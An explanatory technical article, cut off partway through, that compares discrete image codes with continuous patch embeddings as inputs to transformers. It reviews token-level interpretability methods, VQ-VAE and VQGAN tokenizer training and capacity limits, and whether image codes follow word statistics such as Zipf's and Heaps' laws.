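# Discrete image codes and continuous patch embeddings: which is easier to interpret?

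## What does a fixed vocabulary give to someone interpreting a transformer?

Discrete image codes and continuous patch embeddings are two ways of feeding an image to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models. A transformer processes a sequence of vectors, so the image must first be converted into such a sequence. Chameleon and Emu3, which each handle images and text in one network, use discrete codes. A separate image tokenizer matches each region of the image to the nearest entry in a finite learned list, the codebook, and the transformer receives only the index number of that entry, or code. With continuous embeddings, the transformer receives a vector computed from each patch of pixels, without rounding it to a codebook entry.

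Interpretability research tries to work out what the vectors inside a trained network represent and how the network computes with them. Researchers developed many of its methods on text, where every input comes from a fixed vocabulary. Image codes also come from a fixed vocabulary, so the same methods might work on them. That depends on how the methods use the vocabulary, which is easiest to see in text.

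### How a text transformer works

A tokenizer splits text into tokens from a vocabulary that stays fixed while the model trains. GPT-2, a widely studied OpenAI model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 entries. Each entry is a type, and each appearance of it in a text is an occurrence, so "the cat saw the dog" contains two occurrences of the type "the".

The model keeps an embedding table $W_E$ with one learned row of numbers for each type, 1,600 numbers in the largest GPT-2. The token $t_i$ at position $i$ enters the network as its row, $x_i^0 = W_E[t_i]$. All occurrences of a type therefore start from the same vector, apart from information about their position. Each layer then makes two additions to the vector. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network (also called an MLP) transforms what has accumulated at the position itself:

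$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_i^{\ell} + \mathrm{FFN}_i^{\ell}$$

This running sum is called the residual stream, a way of describing transformers that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). After the last layer, an unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) points out that the model is connected to its vocabulary at two places, the embedding table and the unembedding matrix. Between them there are only vectors, which the analyst has to interpret.

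### What an analyst can do with one token

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a short prompt about the word "plasma". The first sentence of the prompt is about how, when people say plasma, they sometimes mean a state of matter. The second sentence repeats that opening up to "when people say", and the model has to supply "plasma" again. The word is a single type in GPT-2's vocabulary, so an analyst can study it in five ways. All five are token-level methods, which rely on tokens having fixed identities.

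The simplest way to interpret a vocabulary entry is to search a large body of text for every occurrence and read the surrounding passages. For "plasma", some will concern physics, others blood or television screens. The search is exact because the index number is the same each time, but it is informative only if the occurrences also share some content that a person can recognise. Text entries also have a spelling, so an analyst who sees "plasma" can make a good guess at its meaning before reading any passages, which a bare index number would not allow.

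The analyst can also compare rows of the embedding table to see which types lie closest to "plasma". This assumes that training has moved each row to a place that reflects how the model uses the type, but rows also reflect other things, including how often the type occurred in training. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) studied OLMo, an open model whose training data are public, and compared the geometry of its rows with the number of times each token had appeared in training. The length of a token's input row, and the distance of its output row from the rows of unused tokens, tracked that count across ten orders of magnitude. Two rows may therefore be similar because both types are rare. If a type hardly ever occurs in the training data, the analyst can learn almost nothing from its row. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), Rumbelow and Watkins first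 documented these "glitch tokens" systematically in 2023, when they found tokens that clustered near the centre of the embedding space and that the models could not repeat correctly.

A third method, the logit lens, is the subject of nostalgebraist's post. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer $\ell$, as though that layer were the last:

$$\mathrm{logits}_i^{\ell} = \mathrm{LN}(x_i^{\ell})\,W_U$$

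LN is the normalisation that the model applies before its final step. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary at every layer and position. In GPT-2, the top entries typically start as nonsense or shallow guesses of the right part of speech, then approach the final answer. On the plasma prompt, the lens ranked "plasma" low until the last few layers, although the model got the answer right and the repetition was obvious.

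The lens assumes that intermediate vectors share coordinates with the output. This need not be true, since a network could rotate its vectors at each layer, perform exactly the same computation, and give gibberish under the lens. According to the post, the coordinates tend to stay the same from layer to layer because each layer only adds to the stream, and because the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over a few big ones. The lens also assumes that vocabulary entries adequately describe what the vectors hold. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *LATENTLENS* that the lens can answer only with single vocabulary items, many of them pieces of words, and that it measures the vectors of every layer against the same fixed references. The assumption of shared coordinates fails in some models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*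 (2023) found that the lens systematically favours some vocabulary items over others until the end of the network. Even a sensible reading shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. Later layers may obscure a token that ranks first at layer 10, as *PatchLens* (2026) notes, and information that the model does rely on may never reach the top of the list.

An analyst can test a token's causal effect more directly by swapping it for another. If the first "plasma" is replaced with "steam" and the model is run again, the change in its prediction measures how much that word mattered. Ferrando and colleagues describe a variant in which the analyst removes the token at position $i$ and records the drop in the probability of the predicted word. Unlike removal, a swap keeps the sequence the same length. The analyst must assume, however, that the two token types differ in a way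 they can name, and that the altered sequence still resembles the model's training data.

Finally, tokens can be used to label a model's features. A feature is a direction in the model's vector space that ideally represents one property of the input. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that finds such directions by rewriting each hidden state as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. To label a feature, an analyst looks at the tokens on which it is most active. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) automates this by giving GPT-4o the 10 tokens with the highest activation and 15 with none, each with five tokens of context on either side, and asking it to describe the pattern in under 20 words. The method assumes that a reader can tell from a list of tokens what they have in common.

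Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35–45% of the features in one widely used set for GPT-2 mainly reconstruct common single tokens. These features are easy to label because they track the vocabulary itself. Other features can mislead interpreters. Ferrando and colleagues cite work on "interpretability illusions", in which a unit's strongest activations suggest one meaning and its moderate activations another. Attention can also make a feature fire at one token because of an earlier one, and *Circuit Insights* (2025) cautions that activations do not always show which input tokens made the feature fire.

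### Five tests of word-like identity

A finite list of symbols is not enough for any of this. Suppose someone gave every region of every image a random number between 1 and 8,192. The result would be a fixed vocabulary, and none of the five methods would find anything in it. The methods need further properties, which together make up word-like identity:

- Recurrence: the code appears often enough, and in enough different images, for an analyst to collect its occurrences and for training to shape its embedding row.
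- Consistent encoding: the same content receives the same code, including when it moves by a few pixels or the light changes slightly.
- Stable meaning across contexts: the occurrences of a code share recognisable content, or fall into a small number of recognisable senses, whatever surrounds them.
- Distinctness: different codes stand for different content, so that exchanging one for another changes what the image shows.
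- Use by the model as a unit of meaning: the transformer's computation depends on which code it received, in a way that matches the code's apparent content.

Encoding is consistent when the same content always gets the same code, and a code's meaning is stable when the code always stands for the same content. Suppose a tokenizer gives every patch of clear sky the code 417, but also uses 417 for denim and swimming pools. Its encoding of sky is consistent, but the meaning of 417 is not stable. If the tokenizer instead uses 417 only for sky, but uses fifty other codes for sky too, the meaning of 417 is stable but the encoding may still be inconsistent. Searching for 417 would then find only sky patches, but would miss most of them.

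The fifth test is the hardest to run because it needs an intervention inside the model. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, show what passing it looks like in text. They searched six language models for features that respond to one vocabulary item. A feature qualified if at least 60% of its 20 most activating tokens were one complete word and its variants, and if its second-highest activation was at least 30% below the highest. In the smallest GPT-2 they found 364 such features, 91% of them in the first layer. In a separate set of experiments, they chose features that resembled rows of the embedding table, deleted them, and measured the logit of the matching token. It fell significantly in 178 of 208 combinations of model, layer and dictionary. With one family of sparse autoencoders, however, the token returned to within twice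 its earlier rank 96–98% of the time. Token identity therefore has a causal role in these models, but the size of a deletion's effect depends on which dictionary the analyst uses.

### Real text tokens as the standard

Text tokens fall short of an ideal word too, so it would be unfair to hold image codes to that standard. Some tokens rarely recur. Land and Bartolo confirmed that typically 0.1–1% of a model's vocabulary is barely trained, and many of these tokens are left over from the procedure that builds the vocabulary. Encoding is not fully consistent, because a typo can turn one familiar token into several unfamiliar ones. The meaning of a token type can also change with context, as with "plasma", and so can the way the model processes it. In one passage that nostalgebraist examined, the traces of three commas faded through the layers at very different rates, although all three entered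 the model as the same type.

Above all, many tokens are fragments of words. A tokenizer may cut "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness", where "h" has no meaning of its own. The model has to combine the fragments into a word, a process known as detokenization. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) traces the idea to a 2022 study that found neurons responding to "Libertarian", which the tokenizer had split into "Libert" and "arian".

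Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested the process by splitting words that are single tokens. They split "cats", for example, into "ca" and "ts", and fed the pieces to Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta. At each layer they found the row of the embedding table closest to the hidden state of the last piece. By layer 15, this was the original word's row more than 80% of the time. Words that the tokenizer always splits have no row of their own, so for these the researchers inserted the last piece's hidden state into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. The model repeated 64% of the words correctly when the state came from layers 5–7. It failed on 22.6% with states from every layer, which suggests that its inner lexicon, if that is the right name for it, is incomplete.

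Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, located the mechanism that rebuilds a word from its pieces. They paired split words that share their last piece, such as "po" + "or" and "err" + "or", where Llama-2-7B rebuilds "poor" well and "error" badly. Then they copied the output of single components from the successful run into the failing one. Copying the attention output of the model's second layer moved the final state 53% of the way to "poor". In pairs that share their first piece instead, like "folder" and "food", copying attention closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the output of the same layer's feed-forward network closed 53%. Attention thus carries a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last piece. The two components had the same roles in twelve models, within the first 6–30% of their layers. The process can also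 fail, depending on how a word is split. Split as "ad" + "vanced", the word "advanced" led to nearly the same predictions as the whole word, but after "advance" + "d" the model predicted continuations such as "raft", as if a new word had begun with the "d".

An image code that means little alone is therefore not necessarily a failure, because the model may combine it with its neighbours into something meaningful, as a language model can combine "ca" and "ts" into "cats". Such combinations are easier to check in text. The researchers knew that "ca" and "ts" should make "cats" and could check the model against a dictionary, but no such dictionary exists for combinations of image codes.

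This raises three questions. Are image codes word-like, judged by the five tests and by comparison with real text tokens? Can people interpret them by any method? Do the token-level methods from text give correct answers when the tokens are pieces of images? A yes to one does not settle the others. For example, image codes might not be word-like but still be interpretable by methods that need no vocabulary. Continuous patch embeddings have no vocabulary of their own, so those are the only methods that could be used on them without borrowing a vocabulary from text.

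## How does an image become codes, and how does it become continuous patch embeddings?

An image tokenizer learns its codebook by compressing and reconstructing images. Training favours codes that help reconstruct the image, whether or not a person could name what they stand for. Continuous patch embeddings need no separate tokenizer. In the simplest version, the transformer multiplies the pixels of each patch by one matrix, which it learns along with its other weights.

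### Rounding features to the nearest code

Most image tokenizers descend from the vector-quantised variational autoencoder, or VQ-VAE, which van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu introduced in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (2017). It has an encoder, a codebook and a decoder. The encoder is a convolutional network that turns the image into a smaller grid of feature vectors. The codebook holds $K$ vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$ of the same length as the features. At each position of the grid, the tokenizer finds the codebook vector closest to the feature $z$:

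$$k = \mathrm{argmin}_j \, \|z - e_j\|$$

This step is vector quantisation, and the index $k$ is the code. A decoder network then produces an image from the codebook vectors $e_k$ at all positions. In one experiment on photographs of 128×128 pixels, the grid had 32×32 positions and the codebook had 512 entries. Each code therefore takes 9 bits, and the grid takes about 42.6 times fewer bits than the pixels.

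A small example shows the effect of rounding. Each feature has two numbers, and the codebook has four entries: code 0 at (0, 0), code 1 at (1, 0), code 2 at (0, 1) and code 3 at (1, 1). The table gives the squared distance from each of three features to each code.

| Feature | Code 0 | Code 1 | Code 2 | Code 3 | Nearest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0.2) | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Code 0 |
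| (0.6, 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Code 1 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.97 | 0.17 | 1.17 | 0.37 | Code 1 |

The features (0.6, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.2) are only 0.2 apart, but they get different codes because the boundary between codes 0 and 1 runs between them. The features (0.6, 0.2) and (0.9, 0.4) are farther apart, at 0.36, but both get code 1, so rounding erases their difference. If a transformer receives only the indices, its input doesn't show that (0.4, 0.2) was close to the boundary.

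A feature near a boundary can change its code for trivial reasons, which makes encoding less consistent. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, which describes an open model from Swiss universities. They considered saving time by running the tokenizer's encoder in bf16, a lower-precision number format, but rejected this because rounding errors alone would have changed 7% of the codes for the same images. Their tokenizer has 131,072 codes, so there are many more boundaries to cross than in the example with four codes.

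### How training moves the codes

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a small change to each weight would change the error. Rounding features to codes disrupts this calculation, because a small change to a feature usually leaves its code the same, making the calculated effect zero, and at a boundary the code jumps. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore use a straight-through gradient, which copies the gradient at the decoder's input back to the encoder's output as if there had been no rounding.

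In the example, the decoder receives (1, 0) in place of the feature (0.6, 0.2). Suppose the reconstruction would improve if the first number the decoder receives were smaller. The copied gradient then lowers the feature's first number, and once that number drops below 0.5, the tokenizer assigns code 0 instead. The gradient is an approximation because it is computed at (1, 0) rather than at the feature itself. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) describes these gradient estimates as biased but effective in practice.

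The full training objective is a sum of three losses:

$$L = L_{\mathrm{rec}} + \|\mathrm{sg}[z] - e_k\|^2 + \beta\,\|z - \mathrm{sg}[e_k]\|^2$$

Here sg (stop-gradient) means training treats the quantity in brackets as a constant. The reconstruction loss $L_{\mathrm{rec}}$ compares the output with the original image. It trains the encoder and the decoder but not the codebook, which the copied gradient bypasses, so the codebook loss, $\|\mathrm{sg}[z] - e_k\|^2$, moves each code towards the features it replaces. The commitment loss, $\beta\|z - \mathrm{sg}[e_k]\|^2$, pulls the features towards their codes and stops the encoder's outputs from growing without limit. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25 and found that values from 0.1 to 2.0 made little difference.

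If the features were fixed, the best position for each code would be the average of the features assigned to it, as in k-means clustering. Code 1 in the example would move to (0.75, 0.3), halfway between its two features. Codes 2 and 3 have no features assigned to them, so the loss does not move them. They stay in place too if training updates the codebook with running averages, a variant that the 2017 paper describes. In that variant, a code's position is the running sum of its features divided by their running count, and when no new features are assigned, both shrink by the same factor.

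A code that starts far from all the features may therefore never be used. *Autoregressive Model Beats Diffusion* (2024), which presents the image generator LlamaGen, compared several codebook designs. The tokenizer used 20.9% of the entries in one design and 75% in another. Xu and colleagues report that older forms of vector quantisation leave most codes unused in a codebook as large as theirs, which is why it was trained with a newer method, index backpropagation quantisation. The nominal size of a codebook is thus a poor guide to how many codes an analyst can study. A code that never occurs fails the recurrence test, and the transformer gets no chance to learn what to do with it, as with the barely trained text tokens that Land and Bartolo found.

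None of the three losses requires a code to mean something by itself, but codes can still come to match meaningful units. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE with 128 codes on recorded speech and labelled each code with the phoneme it most often accompanied. These labels were right 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes. They noted that the encoder and decoder can make a code's meaning depend on the codes before it, which might explain why the match was not closer. An image decoder also works from the whole grid of codes, so the same code may contribute different things to the picture when its neighbours are different.

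### What VQGAN adds

The reconstructions of the original VQ-VAE were slightly blurry. Its image experiments measured squared error between pixels, which heavily penalises a reconstruction of grass if every blade is one pixel too far left. *Taming Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Rombach and Ommer, 2020) introduced VQGAN, a tokenizer meant to let each code cover a larger area without such blur. VQGAN keeps the codebook and the nearest-code lookup but changes how reconstruction quality is measured.

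VQGAN replaces the squared pixel error with a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a pretrained vision network computes from the original and from the reconstruction. It also adds an adversarial loss. A further network, the discriminator $D$, learns to tell patches of real images $x$ from patches of reconstructions $\hat{x}$, while the tokenizer learns to make that harder:

$$L_{\mathrm{GAN}} = \log D(x) + \log(1 - D(\hat{x}))$$

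The discriminator tries to raise this quantity and the tokenizer tries to lower it. The tokenizer minimises $L_{\mathrm{VQ}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{GAN}}$, where $L_{\mathrm{VQ}}$ stands for the VQ-VAE losses with the perceptual loss in place of the pixel error. The weight $\lambda$ stays at zero for a warm-up period. After that, it is the ratio between the gradients of the two losses at the decoder's last layer, recomputed during training so that neither loss dominates.

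Esser and colleagues measured the improvement by FID, a distance between the statistics of the original and reconstructed image sets that is lower when the sets are more alike. VQGAN reached 7.94 with 256 codes per image from a codebook of 1,024, and 4.98 with a codebook of 16,384. The tokenizer of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, reached 32.01 with 1,024 codes per image and no perceptual or adversarial loss.

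A sharp reconstruction can mislead someone interpreting the codes, because the decoder has learned to add plausible detail. Van den Oord and colleagues compressed each frame from a 3D game environment into three codes, or 27 bits in total. The reconstructions kept much of the room layout and the nearby walls, but the decoder filled in textures without any record of the original pixels. If an analyst decodes a code and sees fur, the fur may come partly from the decoder.

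A VQGAN code depends on the surrounding image as well as its own region. The receptive fields of convolutions overlap, and Esser and colleagues added an attention layer at the lowest resolution to bring in context from the entire image. Two regions with identical pixels can therefore receive different codes if their surroundings differ. The researchers intended this because they wanted "context-rich" codes that would leave less work for the transformer. Their transformer generated faces with half a beard when each code represented a region of 8×8 pixels, but it generated coherent faces with regions of 16×16, which let the same number of codes span a larger area.

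### Chameleon's 13,312 bits

Chameleon, Meta's early-fusion model from 2024, uses a tokenizer of this family. *MoMa* (Lin, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024), which builds on Chameleon's architecture, reports that the tokenizer turns a 512×512-pixel image into 1,024 codes from a codebook of 8,192, or one code for every 16×16 pixels. The 8,192 codes and the text tokens share one vocabulary of 65,536 entries. *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (2024) adds that each codebook vector has 256 numbers, and that Meta doubled the share of images with faces when it trained the tokenizer. The codebook may therefore suit faces better than other subjects.

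It is easy to work out how much these codes can hold. One choice among 8,192 takes 13 bits, since $2^{13} = 8{,}192$, so the image as a whole takes at most

$$1{,}024 \times 13 = 13{,}312 \text{ bits} = 1{,}664 \text{ bytes.}$$

The raw pixels take $512 \times 512 \times 3 = 786{,}432$ bytes, about 473 times as much as the codes. This ratio exaggerates the loss, because neighbouring pixels can largely be predicted from one another, which any compression method can exploit. But the codes hold the same number of bits for every image of this size, so a page of print gets no more than a blank wall. A larger codebook helps only a little. The tokenizer of Apertus 1.5 has sixteen times as many codes as Chameleon's, which raises the capacity of each code from 13 bits to 17.

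In small print, a region of 16×16 pixels can hold four letters of 8×8 pixels. Four lowercase letters can form $26^4 = 456{,}976$ strings, even with the font and position fixed. That is more than the number of entries in either codebook, so one code can't distinguish them all. Neighbouring codes can carry some of the information, and real text is more predictable than random letters, but the codes together still have a limited capacity.

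Tests confirm that discrete tokenizers preserve text poorly. *VTBench* (2025) passed images containing text through several of them and had the language model Gemma 3 read the reconstructions. Many tokenizers failed to preserve even the short slogans and titles on film posters, and they did worse on dense academic pages and non-Latin scripts. Xu and colleagues compared the tokenizers of Emu3 and its successor Emu3.5, both from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), on 350 images. Emu3 assigns a code to every 8×8 block of pixels and used 8,372 tokens per image on average, while Emu3.5 assigns one to every 16×16 block and used 2,080. The coarser tokenizer's pixel accuracy was 2.7 decibels lower on average and 3 to 4 decibels lower on documents, charts and medical images. A drop of 3 decibels means about twice the squared error. Xu and colleagues still chose the coarser tokenizer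 for Apertus 1.5 because the same training budget then covers about four times as many images. They think the coarser grid is probably why their models trail other open models at reading text in images.

Although the tokenizer discards detail, its codes are useful to an analyst because they are a complete record of what the transformer received about the image. Two images with the same codes are the same input to the transformer. If the model misreads a street sign, an analyst can decode the codes back into an image and check whether the letters are legible. Garbled letters suggest that the tokenizer lost them, although the decoder may have failed to recover information that was in the codes.

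### The transformer's own row for each code

The transformer usually receives only a code's index and learns a vector for it in its own embedding table, just as it does for a text token. This vector is separate from the one the code has in the tokenizer's codebook. A designer could instead reuse the codebook vector, perhaps after projecting it to the right length.

Xu and colleagues explicitly say that they added an embedding row for every image code to Apertus 1.5, which began as a text model. They set these rows to random values, about a tenth the length of the trained text rows, and the rows adapted during the first stage of training on images. We can infer the same arrangement for Emu3.5 from its technical report, *Emu3.5* (2025). Its codebook vectors have 256 numbers, while the transformer's hidden states have 5,120. Its vocabulary has 282,926 entries, of which 131,072 are image codes.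 A full input table and a full output matrix would together have $2 \times 282{,}926 \times 5{,}120 \approx 2.9$ billion parameters, which matches the reported size of the embedding layers, so each has one row per code. Chameleon's shared vocabulary suggests the same arrangement.

An analyst who compares image codes must therefore choose which vectors to compare. Codebook vectors show how the tokenizer arranged its features, but the transformer never receives them. Even if codes 417 and 9,002 are neighbours in the codebook, their rows in Apertus 1.5's embedding table started out unrelated. Such rows may later become similar because treating the codes alike helps the model predict, or because of a side effect of training, such as the frequency effect that Land and Bartolo measured in text. The index numbers are arbitrary. Renumbering all the codes before training, and reordering the initial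 rows to match, would produce the same model with different labels.

Models that take the same image codes as input can differ in whether they can output them. Apertus 1.5 learned to predict image codes in its first training stage, but Xu and colleagues removed the corresponding rows from the unembedding matrix before release because the models only output text. The logit lens can therefore rank text tokens but not image codes in the released model. Emu3.5 generates both images and text, so its unembedding matrix has rows for both.

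### Projecting the pixels of a patch

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced the Vision Transformer, or ViT, which dispenses with a codebook. They cut the image into patches of 16×16 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a patch is a list $p$ of $16 \times 16 \times 3 = 768$ numbers. One learned matrix $W$ converts the list into a vector of the width that the transformer uses:

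$$x = Wp + b$$

The vector $b$ is a constant offset, which their equation omits. The model then adds a position embedding, because $x$ does not include the patch's location in the image. The original ViT classified images and produced no text. According to *From Pixels to Words* (2026), Fuyu (2023) and EVE (2024) showed that a decoder-only transformer, the kind used for language models, can also process patches without a separate vision network before it.

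The projection need not discard any information. Each patch vector has 768 numbers in the smallest ViT and 1,024 or 1,280 in the larger ones. That is at least as many numbers as the projection takes in, so if the matrix's columns are linearly independent, the exact pixels can be recalculated from $x$. At 16 bits per number, one patch vector in the smallest ViT takes 12,288 bits, almost as much as the codes for an entire image in Chameleon. Training can still shrink some directions until they hardly affect later layers, so the model may not use every detail even if the projection is reversible.

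The analyst gives up types in return. Patches with identical pixels, such as blank margins in a scan, produce identical vectors before the position embedding, but almost any other patch is unique. What the analyst gets instead is a direct link to the pixels. Written out for one coordinate $j$ of the vector, the projection is

$$x_j = \sum_{m=1}^{768} W_{jm}\,p_m + b_j$$

If pixel value $m$ rises by 0.1, coordinate $j$ of the patch embedding changes by $0.1 \times W_{jm}$, whatever the rest of the patch looks like. The 768 weights for a coordinate can also be displayed as a small colour picture, or filter, that shows which pixel patterns raise it. But the same change to a pixel may leave a code unaltered or replace it with an unrelated index, and finding out which requires running the tokenizer's whole encoder.

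Recent models add steps to the bare formula. Google's Gemma 4 12B merges nine patches into one token that covers 48×48 pixels, or 6,912 numbers. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) adapts this design for tokens of 32×32 pixels and puts a normalisation step (LayerNorm) before and after the linear layer. LayerNorm subtracts the average $\mu$ of the patch's values and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. Without its learned scale and offset, the calculation up to the linear layer becomes

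$$x = W\,\frac{p - \mu}{\sigma} + b$$

Within one patch, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are fixed, so the weights still show how the pixels contribute relative to one another. But subtracting $\mu$ turns both a uniformly light grey patch and a uniformly dark grey one into zeros, so they produce the same vector. Continuous inputs can therefore lose information too, though less than codes do.

Some patch embeddings are nonlinear. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) tests one with four linear layers and nonlinear functions between them, inspired by the model Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab. The effect of a pixel then depends on the other pixels in the patch, so no single matrix describes the embedding. In the same study, a model with a plain linear projection lagged furthest behind one with a trained vision encoder on questions about charts and text in images. A linear projection does not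 round its output to a codebook, so quantisation cannot be the only reason models read badly. Even when the embedding keeps the pixel information, the transformer must still learn to recognise letters in it.

### Projecting the output of a vision encoder

Many models that accept images use a formula that looks almost the same but does something else. LLaVA, which *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) presents, connects images to a language model with

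$$H = W Z$$

Here $Z$ is the output of CLIP rather than a list of pixels. CLIP is a separate vision transformer, already trained to match images with their captions. It begins with a linear patch projection and then applies many layers of attention and feed-forward networks. By the time LLaVA applies its matrix $W$, the vector at one position can contain information from anywhere in the image. For example, the vector for a patch of sky might contain information about a boat below it.

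Both designs have a "linear projection" and feed continuous vectors to the transformer, so they are easy to confuse in model descriptions. Besides the standard ViT, which projects pixels, Dosovitskiy and colleagues built a hybrid that projects features from a convolutional network. The difference matters for interpretation because the weights of $W$ apply to pixels in the standard ViT but to CLIP features in LLaVA, and those features need an interpretation of their own.

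| | Image codes | Linear patch projection | Projected encoder features |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters the transformer at each position | A learned row for the code's index | The patch's pixels times one matrix | A vision encoder's output times one matrix |
| Possible inputs | A finite list | A continuous range | A continuous range |
| Can the rest of the image affect it? | Yes, through the tokenizer's encoder | No | Yes, through the vision encoder |
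| How to trace it to pixels | Through the tokenizer | Through one matrix | Through the whole vision encoder |
| Detail lost before the transformer | Much, with a fixed limit in bits | Little or none in the basic form | Whatever the encoder leaves out |

### Which current models use which input

Both kinds of input are in use. Emu3.5, from October 2025, and Apertus 1.5, from 2026, use codes, and Apertus 1.5 reuses the Emu3.5 tokenizer. Xu and colleagues preferred codes because they could convert all their training images once, in advance, and then train on them almost as fast as on text. Codes also let the model learn from images without captions, by predicting the next code as it predicts the next word.

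The two technical reports disagree about how BAAI trained this shared tokenizer. Xu and colleagues write that BAAI trained it only to reconstruct pixels. *Emu3.5*, which is the developers' own account and so the better authority, says that they also trained the tokenizer's decoder to match features from SigLIP, an image encoder trained on images paired with text. The codes may therefore carry some meaning beyond appearance, although this alone does not make them word-like.

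Most of Google's Gemma 4 models take continuous input from a vision encoder. According to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), the encoder has 150 million parameters in the two smallest models and 550 million in the larger ones, except the 12B model, which has no vision encoder and projects raw patches directly. SenseNova-U1 (2026) and NEO-ov, the model presented in *From Pixels to Words*, also work on pixels without a pretrained encoder.

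## Do image codes follow the statistics of words?

In ordinary text, a few words are very common and most are rare, new words appear less often as the text goes on, and grammar limits which words can come next. In *Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens*, Chan, Corona and colleagues tested whether image codes show the same patterns. They found that codes occur far more evenly than words and are much harder to compress or predict. Much of the difference probably comes from how people train tokenizers, and several of the paper's wider claims conflict with its own tables.

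The researchers compared five tokenizers: those of Chameleon and LlamaGen, a VQGAN with 1,024 codes trained on ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and the tokenizer of the image generator Stable Diffusion, counted once for each of two crop sizes. The images came from ImageNet, Conceptual Captions, COCO, XM-3600 and SPIN. For text they used image captions, which COCO and XM-3600 have in 36 languages.

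They turn each grid of codes into a sequence by reading it row by row from the top left, the order in which transformers usually receive it. In Chameleon's 32×32 grid, a code's right-hand neighbour comes next, but the code directly below it comes 32 positions later. The order doesn't affect counts of single codes, but it means that statistics about short runs of codes mostly reflect horizontal neighbours.

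### How often each code occurs

In most languages, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank in a list that starts with the most common word. This is Zipf's law:

$$f(r) \propto r^{-s}, \quad s \approx 1$$

Under Zipf's law, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the first, and the hundredth about a hundredth as often. In one sample of English that *Frequency-Ordered Tokenization for Better Text Compression* (2026) examines, the ten most common words make up over 20% of the text. If Chameleon's 8,192 image codes followed the law exactly, the top ten would account for about 30% of all occurrences, compared with 0.12% if all the codes were equally common.

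Chan and colleagues fitted a power law to the counts and report an exponent $\alpha$ of 4.37 for image codes and 1.71 for words. The meaning of these numbers is clearer in a later study with Chan among its authors. Park, Takamichi and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens*, examined codecs that turn speech into codes. They define $\alpha$ by the share of types that occur $x$ times, $p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha}$, and relate it to the exponent in Zipf's law:

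$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{1}{s}$$

Zipf's law thus corresponds to $\alpha = 2$, and a larger $\alpha$ means that words or codes are used more evenly. Converting $\alpha$ to $s$ gives about 0.3 for image codes and 1.4 for words. With those exponents, the most common word would occur about 660 times as often as the hundredth most common word, while the most common code would occur only four times as often as the hundredth most common code.

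The 2024 paper presents $\alpha$ as the exponent of the rank, so a larger value would mean that frequencies fall more steeply with rank. That cannot be right for the codes, because the most common code would then occur 21 times as often as the second, and the paper reports elsewhere that the codes are used evenly. The confusion affects one of the paper's conclusions about text, where $\alpha$ rises from 1.71 for single words to 3.02 for runs of seven words. The researchers infer that longer runs are concentrated in a few common phrases. On the definition above, the rise means that longer runs are less concentrated, as one would expect, because most runs of seven words occur only once.

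The power law also fits the codes badly. The mean log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the observed counts are under the fitted curve, was −9.72 for codes and −4.03 for words. Part of this gap may arise because the codes have higher counts, and the probability is spread more thinly over them. But the plots also show a worse fit for codes on logarithmic axes, where a power law is a straight line. The words come close to a straight line, while the single codes follow a curve that the researchers describe as lognormal.

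Their abstract nevertheless states that visual languages "adhere to Zipfian distributions". The caption of their own table contradicts this for single codes and reports a better fit only for runs of three or more. Those better fits are weak evidence, because Chameleon's codebook allows 67 million different pairs and over 500 billion runs of three, so most runs of three in any sample occur once. Park and colleagues treat a fit as undefined when more than 90% of the runs in a sample are distinct, because the estimated exponents are then arbitrary and the fit looks deceptively good. Among the audio codecs with a single large codebook, which most resemble these image tokenizers, only one of nine test cases still had a valid fit for pairs. Even so, Park and colleagues repeat the abstract's version of the result, summarising the 2024 paper as having found Zipf-like behaviour in image codes.

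### New codes and new combinations

Heaps' law describes how the number of different words $V$ grows with the length $N$ of a text:

$$V(N) = kN^{\beta}, \quad 0 < \beta < 1$$

If $\beta$ is 0.5, for example, a text has to be four times as long to contain twice as many different words. Chan and colleagues kept a running count of the different codes in the XM-3600 images. Almost all the codes appeared within the first 100 images, whereas the captions kept adding new words at a slowing rate. They call this a higher rate of "token innovation" in images.

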